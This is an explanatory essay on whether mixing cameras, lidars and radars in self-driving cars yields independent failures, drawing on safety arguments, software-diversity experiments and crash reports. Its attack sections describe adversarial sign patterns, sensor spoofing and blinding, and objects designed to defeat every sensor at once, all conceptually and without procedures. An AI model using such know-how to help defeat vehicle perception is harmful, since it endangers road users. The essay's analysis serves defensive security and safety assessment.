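# Sensor diversity, independent failures and the cost of attacking machine perception

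## Why vehicles carry several kinds of sensor

Machine perception is the process by which a computer turns sensor readings into an estimate of its surroundings. In a self-driving car that estimate covers where the road runs, what stands on it and which of those things are moving. Perception feeds planning, which chooses a path, and planning feeds control, which works the steering and the brakes. Each stage relies on the output of the one before it, as Khan, Islam and Hasan explain in *SoK* (2026), so a mistake in perception can carry through to the wheels. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security; this one covers 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception.)

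Many developers guard against such mistakes by fitting several kinds of sensor. Waymo (2024), which runs driverless taxis in American cities, gave its sixth-generation system 13 cameras, four lidars (laser scanners) and six radars, with views that overlap all around the car. Engineers assume that conditions that make one kind of sensor fail will usually leave another kind working, so the car will rarely lose all its sensors at once.

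### What each sensor measures

A camera records a flat, detailed image in colour, which makes it the sensor for reading road signs and traffic lights. It does not measure distance, so software has to infer that from the images. Cameras do badly at night and when the sun shines straight into the lens, according to *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of methods for combining sensors in vehicles. Rain and fog lower the contrast of the image, and raindrops, grime and ice can cover the lens. Waymo (2026) therefore builds cleaning equipment into its cameras and relies on lidar and radar when a camera's view is poor.

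Lidar emits pulses of infrared laser light and times their return. An echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds came from a surface about 30 metres away, because light travels about 60 metres in that time. Pulses sent in many directions produce a "point cloud", a three-dimensional set of points on the surfaces they hit. Darkness has little effect on lidar because it supplies its own light, but heavy rain, fog and dust interfere because the pulses bounce off droplets and particles. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) cites earlier tests in which lidar detected a cloud of dust but not the obstacles behind it.

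Radar uses radio waves, and the change in the echo's frequency also gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, fog reflects almost none of the signal. But radar points are sparser than lidar points and trace outlines poorly, as *A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI* (2025) notes, so a radar may detect that something is approaching without giving enough detail to tell a person from a post.

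These losses vary in severity. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) recorded a test car with camera, lidar and radar in controlled rain and fog, by day and by night, and used the readings to develop a method for detecting when a sensor has degraded and how badly. Some weather can disable all the sensors. During the recording of *RADIATE* (2020), a dataset of driving in bad weather, heavy snowfall could block the sensors within three minutes.

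Two further sensors locate the car itself. Satellite positioning systems such as GPS calculate the receiver's position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. The signals are faint. Tunnels block them and tall buildings reflect them, which leaves the car with a wrong position or none. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. When satellite reception is lost, software can estimate the car's position by adding up these measurements from a known starting point. Small errors also add up. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the estimate 18 metres out after a minute (half the error times the square of the time).

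### From a pedestrian to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 40 metres ahead of a car at night. The camera image contains a dim upright shape. A detection program, typically a neural network trained on labelled pictures, draws a box round the shape and labels it "pedestrian" with a confidence score. Another program finds a cluster of lidar points and draws a three-dimensional box round it. The radar picks up an echo from 40 metres.

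Sensor fusion combines these results into one estimate. In late fusion, each sensor's software has already produced its own detections, and the fusion program has to match them. Khan and colleagues describe a common rule. The program projects the lidar box into the camera image, divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and treats them as one object if the ratio exceeds a set threshold. Early fusion combines the data before detection, for instance by laying the lidar points over the camera image. A network can then learn from both sensors jointly, but this requires more computing and very exact calibration between the two.

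Tracking software links successive detections of the same object and estimates its speed and direction. A prediction program projects the object's path a few seconds ahead, the planner calculates that the pedestrian's path will cross the car's, and the control software applies the brakes.

A miss is a failure to detect an object that is present, as when the camera software overlooks a dimly visible pedestrian, and it can lead to a collision. A ghost is a detection of an object that is not there, such as a pedestrian on an empty road. It can make the car brake hard for nothing, which is dangerous when another car follows closely. But neither error necessarily changes how the car drives. If the lidar still registers a pedestrian the camera missed, sensor fusion may keep the object. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, their survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences,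 that tracking also tolerates an occasional missed detection, and that a ghost obstacle must persist over several frames before the car will brake or swerve for it.

Detecting a pedestrian does not guarantee that a car will stop. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), puts the first detection 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 45 mph and slowing slightly, so it was roughly 100 metres from the point of impact. The software classified the woman first as a vehicle, later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained. Uber's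 design ruled out emergency braking at that point and relied on the human operator, who had been looking down at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

The sensors had registered the pedestrian throughout, so one more sensor would probably have changed nothing. Extra sensors protect against failures in sensing, but they do little when the software misinterprets correct data.

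### Redundancy, diversity and independent failures

Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job. Two identical cameras that point the same way are redundant because one keeps working if the other's cable breaks, but low sun will dazzle both. Engineers call such an event, or any weakness that the components share, a common cause. A joint failure occurs when enough components fail at once to make the whole system fail.

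Diversity means making redundant components deliberately different, so that one cause is less likely to defeat them all. A camera and a lidar can both detect a pedestrian, and glare that ruins the camera image may not affect the timing of laser pulses. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists redundancy and complementary strengths as separate benefits of mixing sensors. Lidar supplies geometry, while the camera supplies the colour of a traffic light. If the camera fails, lidar can still detect the pedestrian but cannot tell a red light from a green one.

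The value of a second sensor depends on how often it fails at the same time as the other. Failures are independent when the chance of all of them occurring together equals the product of their separate chances. Take a camera that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a lidar that also misses one in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian in

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

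of cases. Two sensors of modest quality have become a pair a thousand times better than either. But if the lidar misses exactly those pedestrians whom the camera misses, the pair does no better than the camera alone and fails once in 1,000.

Multiplying the failure rates is also attractive because it reduces the testing needed. A failure rate of one in 1,000 can be observed within a few thousand test encounters, while a rate of one in a million takes several million. A developer who assumes the sensors fail independently can measure each sensor's failure rate and calculate the much lower combined rate, which would be very hard to observe directly. Any error in that assumption then becomes an error in the safety claim.

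There is less evidence from the road for the benefits of sensor diversity than this arithmetic might suggest. Waymo calls multiple kinds of sensor "indispensable" after more than 200 million driverless miles, but its post does not compare vehicles with and without lidar, and the company has an obvious interest in the design it chose. Tesla, by contrast, began dropping radar from its driver-assistance system in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road-safety regulator, covers nine crashes of Tesla cars in poor visibility, one of them fatal. The regulator is concerned that the system fails to recognise glare and airborne obscurants, or to warn the driver in time. In other crashes found during the investigation, the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

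Tesla has stated that newer camera-signal processing eliminates the loss from glare, but in March 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, did not know which cars had it. NHTSA is still investigating. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common" conditions and requests the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The case illustrates how one ordinary condition can weaken every sensor of the same kind, but it does not show how many of the crashes radar or lidar would have prevented.

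### Attacks on sensors

Everything so far concerns accidents. Attackers can also cause misses and ghosts on purpose, and they have three main ways to do it.

Attackers can alter an object or a surface. A printed pattern on a road sign may cause a neural network to mislabel the sign, and software that interprets lidar points may miss an object with an unusual shape. In both cases, the sensor's reading is accurate, but the software misinterprets it.

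Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal that it processes as real. Laser pulses can imitate a lidar's echoes, radio waves can imitate a radar's, and forged satellite signals can shift the position a receiver calculates. The sensor's reading is then false, though everything that processes it may work correctly.

Attackers can also blind or jam a sensor by overwhelming it until it yields no useful reading. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware, that strong light can saturate an optical sensor so that its output sticks at the maximum. A car may be able to recognise that a sensor has been blinded and slow down, but a spoofed reading is harder to catch because it looks legitimate.

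Studies differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the perception software, including its internal parameters. A grey-box attacker knows part of the design, and a black-box attacker works only from the software's inputs and outputs. In the studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, black-box attacks mostly target cameras, while most work on lidar and radar assumes white-box knowledge, which a stranger at the roadside is unlikely to have. Secrecy still gives limited protection because, as Xiao and colleagues observe, an attacker can often study an identical device or read its documentation beforehand.

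Attackers also differ in where they must be and what they want. Most of the hardware studies assume that the attacker must act from a distance, without touching the victim's sensor. An altered object can still deceive a sensor after the attacker has left, but false signals generally require a transmitter within range while the car passes. Zhang and colleagues note that distance and viewing angle limit lidar spoofing and that radar spoofing weakens with distance. An attacker who wants a collision needs the car to miss a real object, while a ghost object is enough to cause a sudden stop. Others may want to make the car drift off its route or ignore a sign, or to put it out of service.

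An adaptive attacker knows of the defence and designs the attack around it. Against a car that combines camera and lidar, an attack that fools only the camera is of little use to such an attacker. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning that Zhang and colleagues tabulated, researchers had evaluated only four against sensor fusion. The success rates of the other 55 are therefore little help in predicting how those attacks would fare against a car with several kinds of sensor. Fusion might have stopped them, or they might have succeeded with a small change.

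*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five camera-radar designs and concluded that fusion alone does not guarantee robustness. Unlike the weather, an attacker can look for the one condition under which the camera and the lidar fail together, and the figure of one in a million then no longer applies. A second sensor may still protect the car by making attacks harder, since the attacker would need more equipment, more precise timing and a longer stay beside the road.

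## How independent accidental sensor failures are

The figure of one joint miss in a million for a camera and a lidar holds only if their failures are independent. Developers have built serious safety arguments on multiplying failure rates in this way, and the more careful arguments allow for some dependence. Even accidental failures may be more dependent than these arguments allow.

### Three subsystems and a vote

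Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the Israeli driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, set out the argument in detail in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their target was at most one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours of driving, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. By their figures, human driving leads to a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and they assumed that society would want machines to do a thousand times better. Aviation rules require that no catastrophic failure be expected during the whole operating life of an aircraft type, which engineers usually translate into the same rate, according to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) in *Modelling software design diversity*.

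Testing a finished car against such a target is hardly possible. A fleet of 3.3 million cars would take a year to drive a billion hours. Even then, a system that averages one dangerous error per billion hours would have a 37 per cent chance of showing none.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose instead to build three subsystems on different technologies. Each subsystem classifies the current situation as dangerous or not, and the car follows the majority. The car then misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it, and reacts to a nonexistent danger only if at least two report it.

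The argument does not require full independence. For any two subsystems A and B it assumes

P(A and B both fail) ≤ c × P(A fails) × P(B fails)

where c limits how far the pair may depart from independence. With c = 1 the two fail together no more often than independence predicts, and with c = 10 they may do so up to ten times as often. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, any given pair misses it together with probability at most cp². Three subsystems form three pairs, which gives at most 3cp² for misses. Ghosts add another 3cp², so the chance of either error is at most 6cp².

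Suppose each subsystem makes at most one dangerous miss and one dangerous ghost per 100,000 hours, so that p = 10⁻⁵. With c = 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target. With c = 10, it is 6 × 10⁻⁹, six times the target. The target can be met only if c is no more than about 1.7. A developer could compensate for c = 10 by improving each subsystem to about one error of each kind per 245,000 hours, so a modest and constant c would not invalidate the argument.

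If subsystems fail independently and at similar rates, the probability that two fail together is roughly the square of the probability that one fails. A developer therefore only has to check each subsystem to about one error in 100,000 hours, which is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that on the order of 10⁵ examples can replace 10⁹.

BMW's engineers use similar arithmetic in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind the company's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In their worked example, three sensors vote on whether to brake for a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. After an allowance for the small sample, their estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors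 fail independently, the vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. A test of the combined system would need about 100,000 encounters to support the same estimate. The numbers are illustrative, and Werling and colleagues assume independence only for "this first analysis".

The result depends heavily on c, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend a small value by reasoning about how each sensor fails. Radar works well in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, while cameras suffer in bad weather but are unlikely to be affected by metal. Cameras and lidars both suffer in fog, heavy rain and snow, but the camera will tend to miss objects and the lidar will tend to report ghosts, and the argument counts these errors separately. A lidar that reports obstacles everywhere would also make the car slow down, so a needless stop would do less harm.

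This is plausible, but the paper does not measure c. The point about fog also seems too simple. In the dust tests mentioned earlier, the lidar detected the cloud but not the obstacles behind it, producing a ghost and a miss at the same time.

### Two channels at Mobileye

Mobileye now describes a somewhat different arrangement in *True Redundancy*, a page on its website. Mobileye says it has built one development vehicle that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. Each channel has to sense every element of the surroundings and build a complete model of them. The production vehicle combines the two channels, with the cameras as its "backbone" and the radar-lidar channel as an addition that lengthens the time between failures.

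Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) contrasts this with ordinary sensor fusion, in which a single model relies on all the sensors together. Mobileye therefore regards such sensors as complementary rather than redundant. The company also claims that each channel needs tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that fuses the sensors early.

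*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) uses the term "incomplete multisensor redundancy" for sensors that each preserve only part of the information the car needs. It also points out that a capability can survive for the car as a whole but be insufficient in one region around it. Building two complete models forces a developer to find such gaps, but it cannot close all of them. For example, lidar and radar do not register the colour of a traffic light, so the camera channel presumably has no full backup for that task.

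Two channels also cannot settle a disagreement by majority. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports a danger, it misses an object only when both channels miss it, with probability at most cp². But it also brakes for a false detection in either channel, and the probability of that rises to nearly 2p. A designer can reduce one error by accepting more of the other, but no simple voting rule for two channels reduces both error probabilities to the order of p².

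Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, quantifies the argument for using two channels. If each channel has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours, and the two are independent, they fail together once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate the 10,000-hour rate within a few months. Weast worked at Intel, which then owned Mobileye.

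Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, has compared the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely it is "that they both crash simultaneously". A software bug is surely very unlikely to crash both at once, but both lose their signal in the same tunnel. Separate hardware and software remove many shared causes of failure, but not those outside the car.

### Why separately built systems fail together

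Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they had separate teams write the same program, hoping that the teams would make different mistakes and that a vote among the programs would hide them. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) surveys the experiments that tested this idea.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known experiment in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for software that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, in a few cases as many as eight. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 130 such tests. Knight and Leveson rejected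 independence with high confidence, and Bishop reports that the programmers tended to make similar mistakes.

Critics objected that students are not professional developers. The objection lost some of its force because Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had meanwhile explained in theory why such a result should be expected of anyone. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program, picked at random from all those a team might write, fails on input x. Two separately written programs then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

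P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is positive, and even independently written programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the result to programs from two different development processes, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

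The covariance is positive when the inputs that are hard for A are also hard for B. It is negative when A's hard inputs are mostly easy for B, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The formula carries over to sensors if x stands for a driving situation. Take again the camera and lidar that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. Suppose that all these misses happen in dense fog, that fog accounts for 1 per cent of encounters, and that in fog each sensor misses one pedestrian in ten. Suppose also that within the fog their misses are completely independent. Both sensors then miss the same pedestrian in

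1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

of encounters. This is a hundred times the one in a million that multiplying the overall rates gives, so c is 100. Neither sensor has affected the other. The fog alone makes their failures coincide, and an attacker who can choose the conditions need not wait for fog.

If a camera misses pedestrians only in low sun, a lidar misses them only in dust, and the two conditions never coincide, the sensors never both miss the same pedestrian. Engineers who mix different kinds of sensor are aiming for this. Bishop describes a software example from a nuclear safety experiment, where some pairs of faulty programs were never wrong at the same time because one fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other always a wrong 0. The claim that fog makes cameras miss objects and lidars report objects that aren't there relies on the same kind of opposite bias.

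A shared specification makes failures less independent. In a German experiment on reactor shutdown software, 12 of the 104 initial faults came from the specification, but so did 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the programmers' individual mistakes but left most of the faults they shared. The rules for labelling training images play a similar role in perception software. If those rules do not cover a person pushing a loaded bicycle, a camera network and a lidar network could both learn the omission.

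Even unrelated faults can cause failures at the same time. In a NASA experiment with 20 programs for an aircraft's motion sensors, two different mistakes affected the module that identifies failed sensors. Both tended to cause errors when a sensor's status changed, which produced bursts of simultaneous failures.

Redundancy still helped in these experiments, though far less than squaring the failure probability would suggest. An average group of three NASA programs failed only a quarter as often as a single program. In a later flight-control experiment with better programs, the improvement was about 13-fold, or 58-fold counting the voting system's ability to correct errors. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that, across the field, there is clear evidence of some gain in reliability but no agreement on its size, and that the assumption of independence is untenable.

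### A fixed share of common failures

Engineers who assess hardware often use a simpler description, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures strikes all the channels at once and that the rest are independent. For two channels that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Weast assigns each channel a failure rate of p = 10⁻⁴ per hour. If one failure in 20 were common to both channels (β = 0.05), the first term would be 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the second about 10⁻⁸, so nearly all joint failures would come from the shared 5 per cent. The pair would fail about once in 200,000 hours, compared with once in 100 million if all failures were independent, and would fall short of Weast's goal of ten million hours by a factor of 50.

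Treating c as a constant is also a problem in this model, because c rises as the channels become more reliable if β stays fixed. In this example the joint failure rate is about 500 times the product of the separate rates, so c is about 500. If engineers make each channel ten times more reliable and β stays at 0.05, the joint rate falls tenfold, whereas it would fall a hundredfold if failures were independent. As a result, c rises to about 5,000. Holding c at 10 when p is 10⁻⁵ is a far stronger assumption than it looks, because it requires β to be below 0.0001, which means that fewer than one in 10,000 of a channel's failures could be shared with the other.

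A single β is crude. Fog may impair both a camera and a lidar but hardly affect a radar, and β doesn't identify which causes to remove. Assessors also tend to estimate it by judgement, because joint failures are too rare to provide enough data.

Safety standards nevertheless require developers to deal with such failures. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, requires designers to include common-cause failures in the failure probabilities they calculate. One of its annexes contains a checklist, with points for measures such as physical separation and diverse technology, and the score leads to a β of between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors. ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars, requires an analysis of dependent failures wherever a safety argument relies on two elements being independent. Developers have to look for causes that could defeat both, such as a shared power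 supply or the same environmental stress, and for failures in one element that would spread to the other. This analysis is mostly qualitative. (Deliberate attacks fall under separate security standards.)

The car standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a camera that cannot see through fog is not malfunctioning. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers such performance limits. Werling and colleagues find this division unhelpful. They think the ISO 26262 principle of resolving every identified error does not suit perception, where some rare errors will always remain.

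Werling and colleagues include shared causes explicitly in their risk model. In one of their examples, rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery. A model that treats these effects as unrelated can underestimate the risk, because late detection and long braking distances tend to occur together. They therefore advise including even a weak influence if it affects several redundant channels. They then simulate many drives in which the shared conditions vary.

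This makes part of the covariance in the Littlewood-Miller formula calculable, but not the part due to conditions that nobody has listed. That gap seems acceptable in a motorway traffic jam at 60 km/h, where there are comparatively few conditions, but is more worrying for a car that has to drive anywhere.

### Measured errors in perception

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...?*, trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or the objects in small photographs, and calculated the correlation between the two networks' errors. Independent errors would give a correlation of 0, and a correlation of 1 means that both networks err on exactly the same images.

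When the two networks had the same training data, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs. Separate training data lowered it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.66 for photographs. Giving the networks different designs or starting values made almost no difference. This fits the software experiments, in which using separate teams was not enough to make failures independent when the teams worked from the same specification.

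Errors were rare on the images where the networks were most confident, but the correlation between the two networks' errors was close to 1, so when one was wrong the other nearly always was too. Mislabelled images might account for some of this. Still, agreement between two confident networks was weak evidence that either was right.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train the networks to make different mistakes by penalising shared ones. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 per cent. A mild penalty worked better, raising the combined pair's accuracy by almost one percentage point.

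Different inputs helped more than different networks did. In another experiment, five networks each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle, as a rough stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.25, without any special training.

These are old and very simple tests, with networks that were wrong far more often than any usable car. Gottschalk and colleagues themselves warn that the findings do not apply directly to sensors as physically different as camera, lidar and radar. The correlations for those may well be much lower. But the safety argument needs them to be lower by a very wide margin. For two subsystems with the same small failure rate p and error correlation ρ,

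P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

so ρ plays the part that β plays in the hardware model. A correlation of only 0.01, which Gottschalk and colleagues consider rare in nature, limits the gain from a second subsystem to a factor of about 100, however reliable each of them is.

They also found another obstacle, perhaps the most serious one, to the claimed reduction in test data. To get the full benefit of redundancy, a developer has to show that ρ is no larger than p. The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so showing that ρ is below 10⁻⁵ takes on the order of 10¹⁰ observations, about as many as directly testing a joint failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰.

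The same difficulty appears in Mobileye's original numbers. Suppose two subsystems each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in a million hours, 10,000 times as often as independence predicts. A test of 100,000 hours would have about a 90 per cent chance of containing no joint failure. So a test roughly long enough to check each subsystem alone is far too short to reveal that the pair is unsafe.

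Developers can get a better estimate by testing in conditions where failures are frequent. In the example above, 1,000 encounters in fog would produce about ten joint misses, enough for a rough estimate. Developers would also need to know how common fog is and repeat the test for every other condition that might affect both sensors.

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, offer a list to start from. Their survey, from November 2026, sorts the faults of cameras, lidars and radars by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and "synergistic" faults in which several causes interact. They judge that independence holds reasonably well for isolated environmental conditions, such as low sun that blinds a camera while the radar keeps measuring distance. They expect it to break down more readily for three of the other categories:

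- Software faults can freeze or delay the data before fusion takes place, so that the car combines readings from different moments.
- Calibration faults, for instance when vibration shifts the sensors relative to one another, put objects in the wrong place while each sensor still appears healthy.
- Synergistic faults, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, can resemble ordinary clutter, and a detector designed for single faults may overlook them.

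Several faults in the survey can affect all three kinds of sensor, including dirt on the protective window, water inside the housing and a crashed driver program. They do not necessarily affect all three at once. A splash of mud might well cover neighbouring sensors together, but a leaking seal may affect only one.

Possenti and colleagues also released software with 94 routines that add simulated faults to recorded sensor data. The software handles the three data streams independently and has not been calibrated against damaged sensors, so it can help test how a car responds to a joint fault but not estimate how often one occurs. Neither this survey nor the other work described here measured how often a camera, a lidar and a radar miss the same object on the road, a measurement needed to judge whether c is nearer to 1 or to 1,000.

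### A vote that rejected the working sensor

Dependent failures can make a spare sensor harmful, because in a voting system two sensors that fail in the same way can outvote a third that works. This happened on XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320 that took off from Perpignan in southern France on 27 November 2008 with seven people on board. It was a check flight before the aircraft's return to its owner, Air New Zealand.

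The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which it meets the air. If the angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that workers had rinsed the aircraft with water three days before the flight without following the recommended procedure. Water entered two of the sensors, froze in flight and held both vanes at nearly the same angle. The flight computers compared the three readings and rejected the correct one because the other two agreed, and the crew did not know that anything was wrong.

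Later in the flight, the crew slowed the aircraft to demonstrate its automatic stall protection at about 3,000 feet, much lower than the check called for. The protection relied on the angle of attack and could not trigger because two sensors were frozen. The aircraft stalled, and the crew lost control while trying to recover. It crashed into the Mediterranean, killing everyone on board.

The BEA blamed the frozen sensors, but also the improvised demonstration, its low height and the crew's failure to stop at the minimum speeds in their test programme. Still, the vote worked as its designers intended, and it discarded the one good reading. A car that follows the majority of three sensors has the same weakness. If fog keeps both the camera and the lidar from detecting a pedestrian, the car will ignore a radar that has detected one.

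## How a deliberate attacker changes the probabilities

In the earlier fog example, dense fog occurred by chance in 1 per cent of encounters, and its rarity limited the number of joint misses. An attacker can wait for fog, or create some other situation in which both sensors do badly, so the rarity of such situations in ordinary traffic gives little protection.

### Average conditions and chosen conditions

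Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, use the term "demand profile" for the probabilities with which different situations confront a system. The profile depends on where and how people use the system, and engineers know it only approximately. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x, and let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the chances that sensors A and B miss a pedestrian in that situation. If the two sensors' misses are independent within each situation, the chance of an accidental joint miss is

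sum over all x of P(x) × θ_A(x) × θ_B(x)

An attacker who knows the sensors well, and can wait for or create any of a certain set of situations, will instead achieve

the largest value of θ_A(x) × θ_B(x) among the situations within reach

P(x) no longer affects the attacker's chance of success once there is fog, though it still affects how long the attacker has to wait for it.

The following figures are invented, but they give an idea of the difference:

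| Conditions | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Glare | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Fog | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

Over all encounters, the camera misses about nine pedestrians in 1,000 and the lidar about four. If these failures were independent, both sensors would miss the same pedestrian in 3.6 of every 100,000 encounters. The true rate is 91 in 100,000, about 25 times as high, and 99 per cent of these joint misses happen in fog.

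An attacker who waits for fog has a 0.09 chance that both sensors will miss, about 100 times the true average and 2,500 times the figure predicted by assuming the sensors fail independently. Glare is the camera's worst condition, but it would be a poor choice because the lidar still works. An attacker who can make an object that each sensor misses with probability 0.9 raises the chance that both miss it to 0.81.

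Such attacks could be almost undetectable in a fleet's statistics. If one encounter in a million involved the specially made object, the overall rate of joint misses would rise by less than 0.1%, yet each car that met the object would have about a four in five chance of missing it. Attacks would have to make up about one encounter in 900 to cause as many joint misses as accidental failures do. A good safety record over millions of miles is therefore weak evidence of security against attack.

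A deliberate attacker also changes the value of some precautions. A company that routes its cars around half of the fog roughly halves the accidental joint misses but leaves the patient attacker's chance at 0.09. If its cars refuse to drive in fog at all, the attacker's best natural condition is glare, with a chance of only 0.0005. But anyone who can imitate fog well enough can then stop the cars.

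Real attackers cannot fully control the errors they cause. Zhang and colleagues found that the surroundings and the attacker's limited knowledge often make attacks less precise. Even where researchers have produced continuous detection errors, noise and changing conditions make those errors less reliable. Fog that weakens a lidar's own pulses would presumably also weaken an attacker's laser.

An attacker also has to find out which situations impair both sensors. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) suggests what a search might find. The study measured how much several perception models disagreed in scenarios with different weather, light and obstructions. Many scenarios caused no trouble. Disagreement was greatest when dense fog coincided with low sun, but a partly hidden object also delayed detection in clear weather. Disagreement is only a rough guide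 to joint failure, though, because it doesn't reveal cases where all the models miss the same object.

### What happens to the vote

In its argument for three voting subsystems, Mobileye bounded the chance of a dangerous error by 6cp², where p is each subsystem's failure probability and c limits the departure from independence. Two subsystems cannot fail together more often than one of them fails alone, so cp² never needs to exceed p, and c never needs to exceed 1/p.

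The multiplier c reaches that ceiling when failures are completely dependent. If p is 10⁻⁵, c is then 100,000 and cp² equals p, so voting no longer has any benefit.

Popov (2017), in *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks*, modelled a less extreme case, an industrial protection system with two different software channels, either of which can do the job. A successful attack adds new inputs on which a channel fails. The system may be more than ten times less reliable when attacks on the two channels are synchronised than when they are independent. Popov calls the findings "not surprising", and they depend heavily on the model's assumptions about the attacker, but they show that any estimate of a second channel's benefit has to specify the threat.

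An attacker can also defeat the vote without making the failures any more dependent. Engineers measure p on ordinary driving, and the figure need not hold under attack. In the example of the specially made object, the two sensors' misses are independent, so c is exactly 1, and yet both sensors miss the object 81 per cent of the time. Three such subsystems that decide by majority would miss it with probability

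3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972

which is worse than the 0.9 of a single subsystem. If subsystems fail independently and at equal rates, a majority vote helps only when each is right more often than it is wrong. A developer who managed to prove that c is small would still need to know p under attack.

### Whether attacks have probabilities

Some security specialists reject calculations of this kind because attackers act on purpose, not at random. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that software engineers once had the same argument. People used to say that probability did not apply to software failures because they were "systematic", meaning that a faulty program fails every time the same input and internal state recur. But nobody knows which faults a program still contains or when a triggering input will arrive, so its users still experience failures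 as unpredictable.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that calling a failure "deliberate" describes how it comes about but doesn't settle when the next one will occur. Attackers are uncertain about the system they are attacking, and its owner is uncertain about them. Probability here means strength of belief, because many attacks are one-off events with no long run of repetitions.

This seems right, but it shows only that a defender has something to be uncertain about. There may still be no good way to estimate the probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini largely concede this. They think statistics may help to forecast vandalism by large crowds but are close to useless for a single attack by a hostile government. They also accept that intruders who discover a weakness may exploit it intensively until someone repairs it, so the rate of earlier attacks is of little use in predicting what follows.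 They see much of probability's value in comparing designs across a wide range of possible numbers and in exposing an expert's reasoning to criticism.

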